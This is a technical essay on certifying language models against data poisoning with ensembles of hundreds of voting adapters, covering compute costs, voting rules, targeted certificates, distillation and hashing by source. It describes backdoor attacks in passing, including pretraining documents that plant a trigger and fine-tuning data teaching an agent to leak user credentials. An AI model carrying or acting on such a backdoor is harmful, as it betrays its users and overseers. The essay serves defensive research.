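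With exact unlearning, a developer who later discovers a poisoned example can remove its influence completely by retraining one adapter. *Towards Scalable Exact Machine Unlearning Using Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Choromanski and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that often avoids even this retraining. The method divides each shard into slices and trains different layers of the adapter on successive slices, so the developer can switch off the layers an example influenced. On an image dataset, this cut the total time for 1,000 deletions 25-fold compared with retraining a single model each time. In a separate test with language models of up to 13 billion parameters, training by slices gave about the same benchmark scores as ordinary fine-tuning.

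### Poison in the shared base

None of these methods' guarantees cover the pretrained base model. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that people ask for deletions only from the fine-tuning data, and Kuo and colleagues state that their method can't remove anything from a model that somebody else pretrained. Ghitu and Wicker limit the certificates in their alignment experiments to changes in the alignment data. The guarantee in the tool experiment has the same limit, and it also excludes the data that taught the base model to follow instructions.

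The 249 changes can't be compared with the 250 documents that can plant a gibberish backdoor during pretraining, because the changes are to fine-tuning examples, each of which can affect only one member. The 250 documents would be in the pretraining data of the base model, which all 500 members share. If the backdoor survived fine-tuning, a prompt with the trigger could make every member give the attacker's answer. The vote would then be unanimous, and the attacker's answer would receive the strongest possible certificate.

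Splitting the fine-tuning data may help such a backdoor survive. Clean fine-tuning sometimes weakens a backdoor, but each adapter here trains on only 100 examples, while a single model would train on all 50,000. No published experiment has tested this.

The right comparison for the tool ensemble is with attacks on fine-tuning data, where it looks fairly good. Its figure of 248 examples is more than the 50 to 90 that taught a single model to switch languages, and about ten times the number that corrupted a small prompt filter. It is well short of the roughly 1,000 examples an agent needed to learn to leak its user's credentials, the closest of these attacks to tool-calling.

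Using a few bases instead of one protects against only a few poisoned pretraining documents. If a developer splits the pretraining data five ways, trains a base on each part, and puts 100 adapters on each base, one poisoned pretraining document can affect 100 votes. Three documents in three different parts can affect 300 of the 500 votes, so the ensemble can certify against at most two. Covering 250 pretraining documents still takes at least 501 separately pretrained bases, with the resulting loss of quality.

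### Would a base trained on vetted data help?

The other option is to train the base only on data the developer trusts and put everything else in the shards. The certificate would then hold as long as the base is clean. Levine and Feizi's experiment with trusted images and untrusted labels had this structure, and it allowed weak ensemble members to become strong.

Research on privacy uses a similar arrangement. *Submix* (2022) starts from a language model pretrained on public text and fine-tunes copies on separate parts of a private collection. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) does the same with LoRA adapters, keeping one base in memory and swapping the adapters. Public web text is safe to put in the base for privacy because it holds no secrets. But it is also the text that strangers can most easily alter, so a defender against poisoning would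 want vetted text in the base and public text in the shards.

Vetting enough text is difficult. Even a model with 1 billion parameters needs about 20 billion tokens by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, which is about 12 million documents at the average length in the gibberish experiments. Nobody could read them all, so the developer would have to judge sources, for example by accepting only publishers with editorial control. The standard would have to be very high, since 250 poisoned documents out of 12 million is one in 48,000. Vetting could make an attack much harder, but it would be an empirical defence, and the proof for the whole system would depend on it.

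A small vetted base would also contain less knowledge, and adapters are poorly suited to adding the rest of the web's. Memorizing the 11 billion tokens in one of 501 Olmo 3 shards would take about 11 billion bits by the estimate above, and the 4.2-million-parameter adapter can hold about 8 million bits. Thinking Machines notes that this way of counting overstates what a model needs to generalize, but the difference is more than a thousandfold. Adapters big enough to memorize a shard would be about as large as the model itself, so they would no longer save storage.

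A vetted base therefore makes most sense when the untrusted data are a small set of examples for a particular job, such as customer feedback, records of tool use or work by outside contractors. In these cases, the developer can also limit how many examples each outsider supplies. If no contractor supplies more than 100, an ensemble of 401 members that always agree could be certified against any two contractors working together.

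## What does it cost to run hundreds of voting models?

An ensemble of 501 members needs about 501 times as much computation for each answer as one of its members, because every member has to process the whole prompt and vote on every token. Splitting the training data limits the computation needed for training, since each member trains on only a small part of it, but a prompt can't be split in the same way.

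Voting token by token also causes delay. Each token depends on the ones before it, so no member can start on the next token until all of them have voted and the system has picked the winner. Every token therefore takes at least as long as the slowest member needs to produce its vote.

### Measured times for 500 members

Ghitu and Wicker timed their 500 tool-choosing adapters on a single L40, a data-centre GPU. One model without fine-tuning took 0.3 seconds to respond. The 500 adapters, run one after another, took 150 seconds. At that rate, the GPU can handle 24 requests an hour instead of 12,000.

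Running the members in parallel shortens the delay but doesn't reduce the total computation. Ghitu and Wicker note that enough hardware would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds. If that took 500 GPUs working for 0.3 seconds each, the total would still be 150 seconds of GPU time, plus some waiting while the machines exchange votes. They consider the hardware needed for real-time replies from 500 members infeasible.

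Adapting only the last three of the model's 16 layers gave a speed-up of up to 5.9 times, to about 25 seconds. The first 13 layers are then identical in every member, so the system can run them once per token and pass the result to each member's own last three. With 500 members, that takes 13 + 500 × 3 = 1,513 layer computations per token instead of 8,000, or 5.3 times fewer. The measured gain is slightly larger, perhaps because smaller adapters are also quicker to swap. The shared layers have to come first because a change in an early layer alters the input to every later one.

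This version is less accurate. Because its members agree less often, certifying against 250 changes would take about 770 of them, assuming the margin held as members were added. Those 770 would need 2,323 layer computations per token, compared with 8,016 for 501 members that differ in every layer, but they would not recover the lost accuracy.

Polling only some of the members limits how many poisoned examples a system can certify against. The privacy system in *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* polls a random 3% of its 80 adapters for each token, or 2.4 on average. But a poisoning certificate can count only the votes that members cast, so a poll of 51 members can certify against at most 25 poisoned examples. A system that runs its members in sequence can still safely stop early in some cases. With 501 members and a target of 250 poisoned examples, a single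 dissenting vote rules out the certificate, so the system can stop there and abstain.

### Operations per token

According to *How fast can an LLM go?*, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. The table applies this estimate to 501 adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model and to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

| System | Operations per token | Compared with one 70-billion-parameter model |
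|---|---|---|
| One 7-billion-parameter model | 14 billion | 0.1 times |
| One 70-billion-parameter model | 140 billion | 1 |
| 501 adapters, in all 32 layers | 7.0 trillion | 50 times |
| 501 adapters, in the last 6 of 32 layers | 1.3 trillion | 9.5 times |

The full ensemble does as much arithmetic as a dense model with 3.5 trillion parameters. A developer with enough compute to run it could instead run a single model far more capable than any member of the ensemble.

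The adapters account for about 0.3% of the total computation, even if they cover all the large matrices. Nearly all the rest is the same pretrained base processing the same text 501 times. One pass can't serve every member, because each adapter changes the output of the first layer it modifies. The later layers then receive different inputs for each member, even though the base's weights are the same.

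Processing the prompt also takes time. *How fast can an LLM go?* estimates that hardware capable of about 4 quadrillion operations per second needs 37 milliseconds to process 1,024 tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model. The same hardware would need about 1.8 seconds to process them with the full ensemble.

### Serving many adapters at once

Operation counts overstate the time for small batches. When a GPU generates text for one user, it spends most of its time loading weights from memory, as Schreiber explains in an article for the AI company Aleph Alpha. If many members share a base, the GPU can load each of the base's weights once and use it for all of them. Extra members then add little time until arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. *Serving LLaMA 3-70B on TPUs* puts that point at a batch of about 120 for one configuration of Google's chips. Ghitu and Wicker ran the members one at a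 time, so they didn't get this speedup, and one GPU could take less than 150 seconds.

Software for such batches already exists, because companies often host many customers' adapters on one base model. *S-LoRA* (2023) served 2,000 adapters at once on a single GPU, while a system that kept a full copy of the model for each adapter could fit fewer than five. But each customer's request needs only one pass through the model with one adapter. An ensemble needs a pass with every adapter, so sharing the base model saves memory without reducing the number of passes.

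*LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports speeds for vLLM, a widely used engine for running language models, on an H100 GPU. With a 7-billion-parameter model and 256 requests in a batch, generating one token for every request took 35.7 milliseconds with eight adapters and 80.0 milliseconds with 128. A 501-member ensemble would need two such batches, so one user would wait at least 160 milliseconds for each token, which is about six tokens per second. The same GPU could give 256 ordinary users 28 tokens per second each.

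The real speed would probably be lower, because every request in the ensemble's batches would use a different adapter. On a workload with 128 adapters, vLLM produced about 1,650 tokens per second, including the time to read prompts. Divided among 501 members, that is about 3.3 tokens of finished text per second.

Li and colleagues raised the output to about 4,200 tokens per second with two techniques. Most of the gain came from the first, which stops reserving GPU capacity that the adapters don't use. An ensemble could adopt it without changing what its members compute. The second technique switches an adapter off partway through a reply and lets the pretrained base finish. In an ensemble, members whose adapters had been switched off would vote as copies of the base, so agreement would rise even though the members had learned nothing more.

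Compressing the base model to fewer bits per weight makes each pass faster but doesn't reduce the adapter's work. In *EpiLoRA*, Tran and Yu (2026) found that one adapter added 16% to the response time of an 8-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, and 43% with 4-bit weights. Their software merges the base and adapter calculations more closely. With 32 adapters, it generated 5% to 9% more text per second than vLLM on seven of nine combinations of GPU and model. Gains of that size barely offset a 501-fold increase in computation.

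### Reading the prompt once

Sharing the work of processing the prompt could save more. A model caches intermediate results for each token it reads so that it doesn't have to reread the text for every new token. Each adapter normally builds its own cache. In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (Rajput, 2026), the pretrained base reads the prompt with the adapters switched off, and each adapter then continues from the base's cache.

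With a 1.7-billion-parameter model and a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, this cut an adapter's time to its first token from 486 milliseconds to 30, not counting the 417 milliseconds the base model needed to process the prompt once. Getting a first token from each of 501 members in sequence would take about 15 seconds instead of about four minutes. The certificate would still hold, because each vote would depend only on the shared base and the member's own adapter.

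On mathematics problems, one trained adapter lost 4.6 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 0.8, but only the larger loss was statistically distinguishable from zero. Scores on questions about long documents fell by 4.5 to 6.6 points. *Activated LoRA* (2025) avoids the mismatch by training adapters that leave the processing of the prompt unchanged. With either method, each member still has to process every newly generated token separately.

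Memory is also a problem. In Rajput's tests, the cache for the long prompt took up 940 megabytes, and the software copied it for each adapter. At that size, 501 copies would need about 470 gigabytes, far more than the adapters themselves. *LRAgent* (2026) reduces this by storing one shared cache and a small correction for each adapter. However, the shared part can come from whichever adapter read the text first, so in a partition ensemble, a poisoned member could influence every other member's vote. That would invalidate the certificate, so the shared cache has to come from the base model alone.

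### Voting on phrases

Members can also vote less often. In Ghitu and Wicker's phrase-level scheme, each member writes the next $t$ tokens on its own, and the ensemble adopts the phrase with the most votes. With five-token phrases, a 100-token reply needs 20 rounds of waiting for votes instead of 100.

The effect on computation depends on the certificate. For a stability certificate, phrase voting saves none, because every member still has to generate every token. For a validity certificate, Ghitu and Wicker prompt each member again at every token of the harmful sentence they want to rule out. With $S$ members, a sentence of $T$ tokens and a cost of $C$ per prompt, they estimate the total as

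$$S \times T \times C \ \text{ for single tokens}, \qquad \frac{S \times T \times C}{t} \ \text{ for phrases}.$$

For 501 models and a 100-token sentence, voting on five-token phrases instead of single tokens reduces the number of prompts from 50,100 to 10,020. Even with single tokens, 501 passes should be enough, one per model, because the harmful sentence is fixed in advance and a language model can compute its predictions at every position of a known text in one pass.

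Longer phrases usually weaken the certificate because members that differ in a single word vote for different phrases. Suppose 501 members vote on five tokens, and at each token a different group of 40 all choose the same alternative word. With token voting, every winning token gets 461 votes to 40, which gives a radius of 210. With phrase voting, the winning phrase loses the votes of all 200 members in those groups. It gets 301 votes to 40 for each alternative, and the radius is 130. With ten tokens and the same pattern, the winning phrase gets 101 votes and the radius drops to 30.

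Phrase voting can do slightly better than token voting if the same 40 members dissent every time, because their votes may split among many phrases and leave the runner-up with fewer votes. Ghitu and Wicker tested 20 members and found that five-token phrases gave certificates similar to those for single tokens. They expect weak margins if the phrase is the whole reply.

Some disagreement is normal even among closely related models. In *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) trained 128 adapters on one small base model for a privacy system and had them vote on each token. About 83% of the votes were unanimous, so a 20-token phrase would contain three or four disputed tokens on average. Members of a partition ensemble would probably disagree more often because they share no training records, whereas each record in the privacy system went to half of the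 adapters.

Speculative decoding reduces the waiting without combining tokens into phrases. One model drafts several tokens, and the others check the whole draft in a single pass. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) adapts the technique to groups of models. A partition ensemble could use its pretrained base to draft tokens and keep those before the first one that loses the vote. The reply and its certificate would be the same as with ordinary token voting. This would again mainly reduce delay. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Speculative Decoding* that checking takes most of the running time even with one large model, and here 501 members would check every draft.

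### Training one model on the ensemble's answers

A developer could run the ensemble only on a fixed set of prompts, train a single model, the student, on its answers, and use the student for every later reply. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced this design, called PATE, to protect private data. At 150 seconds each, 50,000 ensemble answers would take one L40 about 87 days.

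PATE's guarantee concerns privacy. For a poisoning certificate to carry over to the student, the developer would have to prove that $r$ poisoned examples could not have changed anything used to train the student. Training with a fixed seed and a fixed order would then produce exactly the same student with or without the poison, so its answer to every prompt would be certified against $r$ poisoned examples.

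This only works if the student starts from a clean base and the attacker can't influence the prompts. Levine and Feizi similarly assumed trusted images when they certified against changed labels. A high median radius is not enough, because every token of every training answer must have a radius of at least $r$, which is much harder to achieve.

Discarding the answers whose vote gaps are too small doesn't solve the problem, because poisoned examples also shift the votes that determine which answers to discard. They could therefore change the student's training set without changing any answer in it. The developer can rule this out only if no vote gap lies within $2r$ votes of the cut-off. The developer could instead prove that at most a certain number of answers could change and that the student can withstand that many, but this requires proving that a single model can withstand altered training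 examples, which is the problem the ensemble was meant to solve.

Without a proof, distillation gives limited protection. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier backdoors didn't pass from a teacher model to its student, but they built one that did by making its trigger from tokens common in ordinary training text. A student can also pick up traits from text that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes earlier work in which students picked up traits from sequences of numbers when they shared a base model with the teacher, and notes that backdoors can spread this way too. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed that traits can transfer, although the effect was much larger in Qwen models than in Gemma and almost absent in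 Ministral.

A validity certificate for the training answers would therefore not be enough, because the attacker could still change the wording of harmless answers, and the new wording could carry a hidden trait. A stability certificate prevents this, because the student's training text would be the same token for token.

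## Can a sharper certificate make do with fewer models?

Sharper certificates can reduce the number of models needed when the members disagree. But none can certify against 250 poisoned examples with fewer than 501 models if the proof assumes that one poisoned example controls a member's vote, because an attacker who controls more than half of the members can decide any vote among them. To use fewer models, a defender has to prove that each member withstands several poisoned examples, or limit the attacker by something other than the number of examples, such as the number of websites.

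### Overlapping training sets

In a plain partition ensemble, each training example goes to only one member. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) send each example to several members. The defender picks numbers $k$ and $d$, cuts the data into $kd$ small parts, and copies each part into $d$ of $kd$ training sets. Each training set then holds $1/k$ of the data, as in a plain ensemble of $k$ members, but the defender has to train $kd$ members.

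With $k = 50$ and $d = 32$, that means 1,600 members instead of 50. A poisoned example now reaches 32 members, but 32 votes out of 1,600 is the same share as one out of 50. The gain comes from knowing how those 32 members vote. Suppose 24 of them choose the winner and eight choose the runner-up. The attacker can switch the 24, which narrows the gap by 48 votes, but gains nothing from the eight. Without this information, the proof would have to assume that all 32 could switch, narrowing the gap by 64. The certificate computes this figure for every part of the data, then assumes that the attacker poisons the $r$ parts that do the most damage.

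The theorem also implies a limit on how much overlap can help. Averaged over all the parts, one poisoned example can narrow the vote margin $m$ by $(1+m)/k$, compared with $2/k$ under the plain rule. The $r$ most damaging parts are at least as bad as the average, so roughly

$$r \le \frac{k\,m}{1+m} \ \text{ with overlap}, \qquad r \le \frac{k\,m}{2} \ \text{ without}.$$

At a margin of 0.5, certifying against 250 poisoned examples could at best take $k = 750$ instead of about 1,000, so each member could train on a third more data. At a margin of 0.2, $k$ could at best fall from about 2,500 to 1,500. With a unanimous vote, the two formulas give the same $k$, so overlap doesn't reduce it. The defender still has to train $kd$ members, which is 24,000 for $k = 750$ and $d = 32$.

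The measured gains were small. The table shows the share of test images that were both correctly classified and certified.

| Images | Data per member | Members, plain | Members, overlapping | Poisoned images | Certified, plain | Certified, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1/1,200 | 1,200 | 38,400 | 300 | 77.1% | 80.2% |
| Colour photographs | 1/50 | 50 | 1,600 | 10 | 46.4% | 50.3% |
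| Colour photographs | 1/250 | 250 | 4,000 | 20 | 34.0% | 37.6% |
| Traffic signs | 1/100 | 100 | 3,200 | 15 | 30.2% | 35.0% |

With 1,600 members, the new certificate gave 38% of the colour photographs a larger radius than the plain rule gave for the same votes, by 1.2 poisoned images on average. Accuracy hardly changed, because each member had as much data as before. This is a small gain for 32 times the training, and a language model would also have to run 32 times as many members for every token.

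Letting $d$ grow without limit amounts to training members on random samples of the data, which other researchers had already tried. Wang and colleagues note that the certificates from this sampling approach hold only with a stated probability, so errors build up as a system answers more prompts. The certificates were also weaker, covering less than 40% of the test images against ten poisoned photographs, compared with more than 46% for plain partitioning.

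### A second round of voting

Each model calculates a score for every possible answer, but a plain vote ignores how the models that chose a losing answer scored the top two. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses those scores in a second round. Each model first votes as usual, and then every model votes for whichever of the two leading answers it scored higher.

Suppose 100 members cast 50 votes for A, 25 for B and 25 for C. The gap of 25 certifies A against 12 poisoned examples. If every supporter of B or C ranks A second, A wins the run-off by 75 to 25, and that gap of 50 would be enough to certify A against 24 poisoned examples.

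The attacker could also knock A out in the first round by getting both B and C to match or overtake it. Seventeen poisoned examples could cut A to 33 votes and leave B and C with 34 and 33, so a tie-break could eliminate A. With 16, A still has 34 votes and B and C have only 66 between them, so they can't both catch up. Alternatively, the attacker could get C into the run-off in place of B, which helps if C would do better against A. The certificate has to cover every route, so its radius is the smallest one calculated for any route, which is 16 here.

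A run-off takes almost no extra computation, because the members have already computed the scores. Rezaei and colleagues raised the share of certified images by up to 4.8 percentage points when they added a run-off to overlapping training sets. In some cases, a run-off among members trained on disjoint sets did better than overlapping sets without one, with about a thirty-second of the training. Rezaei and colleagues also tried giving each member extra training, and this version beat the earlier overlapping method by as much as 27 points. The run-off accounted for less than four points of that improvement, so better members mattered more than the voting rule.

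### Ruling out one harmful answer

The methods described so far give stability certificates. For validity certificates, Ghitu and Wicker developed Targeted Partition Aggregation, which calculates how many poisoned examples it would take to make a particular harmful answer win.

Suppose 100 members split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four harmless answers, and nobody votes for the harmful one. The top two answers are ten votes apart, so the leading answer is certified as stable against only four poisoned examples. A fifth could tie the top two, but that would only replace one harmless answer with another. To make the harmful answer win, the attacker has to raise its vote count from zero to above those of all four harmless answers.

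The cheapest way is to take votes from whichever answer is in front. The first ten poisoned examples lower the leader from 40 to 30 and give the harmful answer ten votes. Two answers now share the lead, and the attacker has to lower both. After $x$ poisoned examples in total, the harmful answer has $x$ votes and the two leaders have $70 - x$ between them. Each leader must have at most $x - 1$, so

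$$70 - x \le 2(x - 1), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x \ge 24.$$

If 24 votes switch to the harmful answer, it wins with 24 votes, while the two original leaders have 23 each and the other answers still have 20 and 10. If only 23 switch, one of the original leaders has 24 and still wins. The certified radius is therefore 23 for validity, compared with 4 for stability.

The published formula gives the same answer if its symbols are read correctly. Let $s$ be the number of leaders that the attacker ends up lowering together, $V$ the vote total of the $s$-th largest answer, and $\Phi$ the number of votes the harmful answer has by the time those $s$ leaders are level. The number of poisoned examples needed is

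$$\Phi + \left\lfloor \frac{(V - \Phi + 1)\,s}{s+1} \right\rfloor = 10 + \left\lfloor \frac{(30 - 10 + 1) \times 2}{3} \right\rfloor = 24.$$

(This form assumes that the harmful answer starts with no votes. Any it already has would reduce the cost.)

The indexing must start from one, which makes the second-largest total 30. Starting from zero would make it 20 and the result 17. The calculation of $\Phi$ must also count a drop once for each leader lowered, since lowering two leaders by ten votes each frees 20 votes. Counting the drop only once gives a result of 20, but the proof supports 24 because it moves every removed vote to the harmful answer. Both mistakes make the radius too small here, so the certificate would be weaker than necessary but still valid.

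A divided vote helps the attacker here too. If all 100 members agreed on one harmless answer, the harmful one would need 51 votes to win instead of 24.

The certificate applies only to harmful answers that the defender names in advance. A list of valid tool calls can be complete, but a warning against mixing bleach and ammonia can be phrased in too many ways to list. The defender can check a long list and take the smallest radius, but an attacker can train the model to use a sentence that isn't on the list.

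### Certifying many prompts together

A collective certificate guarantees a minimum number of answers in a batch that would survive an attack, without identifying which ones. It can be stronger than separate certificates because the attacker must choose one set of members to poison for all the prompts. Wang and colleagues give the example of two test inputs where an attacker can change either answer but not both. Separate certificates cover neither input, while a collective one guarantees that at least one answer survives.

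To compute the guarantee, the defender solves an integer program, an optimization problem in which each member is either poisoned or not, to find the set of $r$ members whose corruption would change the most answers. If the worst set changes 30 answers out of 100, at least 70 stay the same whichever $r$ members are poisoned. Ghitu and Wicker adapt the method to text and suggest using it for conversations. The attacker's task is harder if an attack counts as successful only when the model repeats its harmful advice after the user asks "Are you sure?"

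This is useful against an attacker who wants to damage a service generally. It helps much less against a backdoor, because an attacker who cares about one triggered prompt can use all the poisoned examples to target that prompt.

### Results with 20 members

Ghitu and Wicker compared these certificates on the three ensembles of 20 models they trained on human preference data. The table shows the share of prompts for which each method certified the first token against nine poisoned examples. The multi-prompt figures come from batches of 100 prompts.

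| Pretrained base | Stability: plain vote | Stability: run-off | Stability: multi-prompt | Validity: targeted | Validity: targeted, multi-prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 45.5% | 62.0% | 46.3% | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 9.6% | 42.4% | 9.4% | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 22.5% | 53.9% | 22.1% | 38.6% | 92.6% |

The run-off made a large difference, but part of it may be due to how the members voted. If every member always voted for its highest-scoring token, a member that chose the runner-up in the first round would do so again in the second. A single such vote would leave the run-off at 19 to 1 at best, which nine switched votes can tie, so the run-off could add very little at this budget. In the experiment, however, the members picked their tokens with some randomness (a temperature of 0.25). A member that picked the runner-up might still have given the winner a higher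 score, and the run-off would count it for the winner. A defender might get much of the same benefit by having every member vote for its highest-scoring token in the first round.

Longer replies remained hard to certify. Against nine poisoned examples, the run-off raised the average number of stable tokens at the start of a reply from 0.25–0.5 to 0.8–1.3. Against five, the average with the run-off was 3.2–4.5.

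The multi-prompt certificate hardly changed the stability results at nine poisoned examples. This is probably because nine members out of 20 is so close to half that the same nine can overturn almost every divided vote. It helped more with smaller budgets. For Gemma2-2B and five poisoned examples, the share rose from 45% to 54%. (The slight falls in the table can't be real losses, because a collective certificate is never weaker on the same prompts. The batches presumably contained a somewhat different selection.)

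The validity tests used the less safe of two replies in the preference data as the harmful text. The researchers gave each ensemble the beginning of that reply and checked whether an attacker could make the ensemble continue it. Against nine poisoned examples, the targeted certificate ruled out the harmful continuation for eight or nine tokens on average. The members also voted with less randomness than in the stability tests, so the two halves of the table are not directly comparable.

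The figures above 90% in the last column look too high. For Gemma2-2B, the targeted certificate failed on 34% of prompts at a budget of seven. In a typical failure, the leading answer has 14 of the 20 votes, so switching seven of them to the harmful answer would produce a tie. If nine members picked at random all switched to the harmful answer, it would win about 78% of the time. An attacker choosing the best nine for the whole batch would do at least as well, so about a quarter of all prompts should be vulnerable, but the reported result implies that only 4.5% are.

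A possible cause is a condition in the published program that contradicts its proof. The program restricts the attacker to members that already vote for the harmful answer, but according to the proof, those members can't be exploited any further. If the calculation followed the program as written, it would have greatly overstated the guarantee. The stability results show no sign of this problem. Until somebody repeats the calculation, the single-prompt figures are safer to use.

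Even if every figure in the table were correct, these methods couldn't raise the ceiling. With 20 members, 11 poisoned examples can give the attacker 11 votes, which is a majority however the other nine are counted. That majority wins both rounds of a run-off and wins on every prompt in a batch. With 501 members, 251 poisoned examples can do the same.

### Proving that each member resists some poison

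The ensemble could be much smaller if the defender could prove that every member withstands some poison. Suppose an attacker provably needed at least ten poisoned examples to switch any one member. With 250, the attacker could switch 25. An ensemble of 51 that all agreed would still give the original answer, by 26 votes to 25. In general, if switching a member takes $q$ poisoned examples, a unanimous ensemble needs

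$$S \ge 2\left\lfloor \frac{r}{q} \right\rfloor + 1.$$

Going from 501 members to 51 would give each one nearly ten times as much data and cut the computation per answer almost tenfold.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues built a certificate of this kind, called EnsembleCert, for attackers who change training labels. It first calculates, for each member and each possible answer, how many labels an attacker must flip to get that answer. It then finds the smallest total number of flips that would change the ensemble's vote. Suppose five members all agree, and switching them to a rival answer takes 3, 5, 8, 20 and 40 flips respectively. The attacker must switch three of them, and the easiest three take 16 flips in total, so the answer is certified against 15 flips, compared with two under the plain rule.

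The example also shows why high average resistance isn't enough. If changing the vote of 25 of the 51 members took a thousand poisoned examples each, but changing the other 26 took only one each, 26 poisoned examples would still be enough to change the answer.

With more than two answers, switching a vote from the winner to the rival closes the gap by two, while other switches close it by one. The attacker therefore faces a version of the knapsack problem, which is to reach a required value with the least total weight. Mohgaonkar and colleagues show that a computer can solve it exactly in time that grows with the square of the number of members. Combining the members' certificates therefore takes little computation, and the hard part is getting a certificate for each member.

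For that, they used neural networks of infinite width, a mathematical idealization. Training such a network is equivalent to a simpler method that compares a new image with each training image. In one of their two versions, they chose the training settings so that each training image has a fixed weight, given by its similarity to the new one, and its label only decides which side the weight counts towards. If the weights for an answer add up to 80 and those against it to 20, the attacker has to flip labels with a total weight of just over 30 to change the answer. Flipping the heaviest ones first takes the fewest flips. This gives the exact number of flips needed when there are two classes, and close upper and lower bounds when there are more.

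On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ten members certified a median of 219 label flips, while the plain rule could certify at most five with that many members. With 1,000 members of the same kind, the median fell to 173, because each member had so few labels that a single flip could often change its prediction. On handwritten digits, 12 members certified a median of 356 flips and 1,200 certified only 82. These medians cover only the images that the ensemble classified correctly.

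The comparison makes small ensembles look somewhat better than they are. Levine and Feizi certified at least 392 label flips for half the test photographs with 1,000 ordinary networks, even though they counted misclassified images as failures. EnsembleCert therefore shows that ten members can do far better than the plain rule allows, but it does not set a record for label flips on that dataset. Its result also depends on training that limits the influence of each example, which can lower accuracy. With weaker limits, adding members increased the certified radius.

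In some tests, partitioning was unnecessary. In a test of ones against sevens, a single wide network trained on all the digits kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at a budget where the best ensemble's had dropped to zero. On the colour photographs, a single network could still certify some images against 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the training set.

None of this is easy to apply to language models. The calculation requires trusted inputs, because the weights depend on them. An attacker who writes new documents supplies both the inputs and the labels, and each new document adds a weight the attacker chooses. The closest match in language-model training is probably preference data where the developer wrote the replies and outsiders only marked which was better. Even then, the developer would need a certificate for the way the model itself learns from those marks.

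The certificate is also only approximate for real networks, because they have finite width, though their outputs get closer to those of the idealized network as they get wider. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, using an existing method that tracks how far poisoned data could move each weight during training. Certificates improved for small ensembles there too, but they describe the method's bounds as very loose, often becoming useless after a few training steps when there are many classes. A language model has tens of thousands of classes, one for each token, and trains for thousands of steps.

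Experiments with real attacks can't provide the missing number, because each one tests a particular attack, but a proof has to cover the most damaging examples possible.

### Counting websites or contributors

A defender can also have the certificate count poisoned sources instead of poisoned examples. Wang and colleagues point out that training data often come from many users and websites, but their method hashes individual examples. If the hash used only the name of the source, all the documents from one website would land in the same shard. An attacker who controlled that website could add, rewrite or delete any number of documents there and still affect only one member of the ensemble. The proof is the same as before, with $r$ counting sources.

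Hashing by source can greatly reduce the number of models needed when a few sources supply many examples each. For the outside contractors who each provide up to 100 fine-tuning examples, certifying against any two of them takes 401 unanimous members if the hash uses the examples, but only five if it uses the contractor's identity. Hashing by identity also means the developer no longer needs to cap each person's contribution. The agent backdoor took about 500,000 documents. If the attacker had to place them all on 250 websites or fewer, hashing by website would require 501 members instead of about a million.

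The saving depends on how hard it is to obtain new identities. Buying an expired domain costs money, while opening another free account may cost nothing. The hash should use the registered domain, because hashing full web addresses, or subdomains that an owner can create at will, would give no such protection. For contractors, the developer would have to check that two accounts don't belong to the same person. An attacker who posts comments on other people's sites gets around the limit entirely, because 250 comments on 250 sites count as 250 sources.

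Assigning each source to a single member also limits what the others learn. All of Wikipedia would go to one member, and the other 500 would train on its text only where other sites had copied it. A hosting service with millions of independent authors would count as one source if they share a domain. Shards would differ greatly in size and subject, so the members would probably disagree more often, which would narrow the margin and raise the number of members needed.

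The approach fails completely for some data. The data in the tool-calling experiment covered only 150 tools. If each tool's provider had supplied its own examples, hashing by provider would have filled at most 150 of the 500 shards. Only one member would have learned to use any given tool, and it would always have been outvoted. Facts found in only a few documents pose the same problem.

### Splitting the words of each text

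*TextGuard* (2023) also changes the unit of division, splitting the words of each text among the members instead of giving each member whole texts. Ghitu and Wicker describe it as a defence for text classifiers against backdoors triggered by particular words, based on sharding and a majority vote.

A hash assigns every word in the vocabulary to a group. One member trains on the words of the first group from every text, another on those of the second group, and so on. The system splits each new input in the same way. A trigger of three words can fall into at most three groups, so at most three members ever come across any part of it, in training or in use. The others can't learn to react to it, even if it appears in half a million documents. By the usual count, a trigger of $p$ words requires a gap of at least $2p + 1$ votes:

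| Words in the trigger | Smallest unanimous ensemble | Share of the vocabulary each member sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 7 | 1/7 |
| 20 | 41 | 1/41 |

The number of models needed depends on the length of the trigger, not on the number of poisoned documents. The certificate also covers the trigger itself, which a plain partition ensemble does only on the assumption that clean models ignore it. But it protects only against the trigger words. A poisoned text's wrong label goes into every group along with its words, so false labels could still make all the models less accurate.

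Classifiers can tolerate this kind of splitting because a few words are often enough to determine the label. A member that receives only "terrible" and "boring" can still classify a film review as negative, although one that receives "good" without the "not" before it will misclassify the review. A model that writes text needs nearly all the words in order. A member limited to a seventh of the vocabulary couldn't follow an instruction or write a grammatical sentence, and most of the tokens in a reply would fall outside that seventh.

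The attacker also chooses the length of the trigger. A long passage could reach every group, and a trigger based on style or sentence structure needn't contain any particular word.

For images and tables, a related defence splits the features of each example among the members of the ensemble. Zhang and colleagues note that it covers attackers who modify existing training examples but not those who insert or delete them, and that it can't handle a trigger whose position varies between inputs. It therefore doesn't cover an attacker who adds training examples by publishing new web pages, or one who can place a trigger phrase anywhere in a prompt.

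## How well does a small ensemble resist attacks beyond what it certifies?

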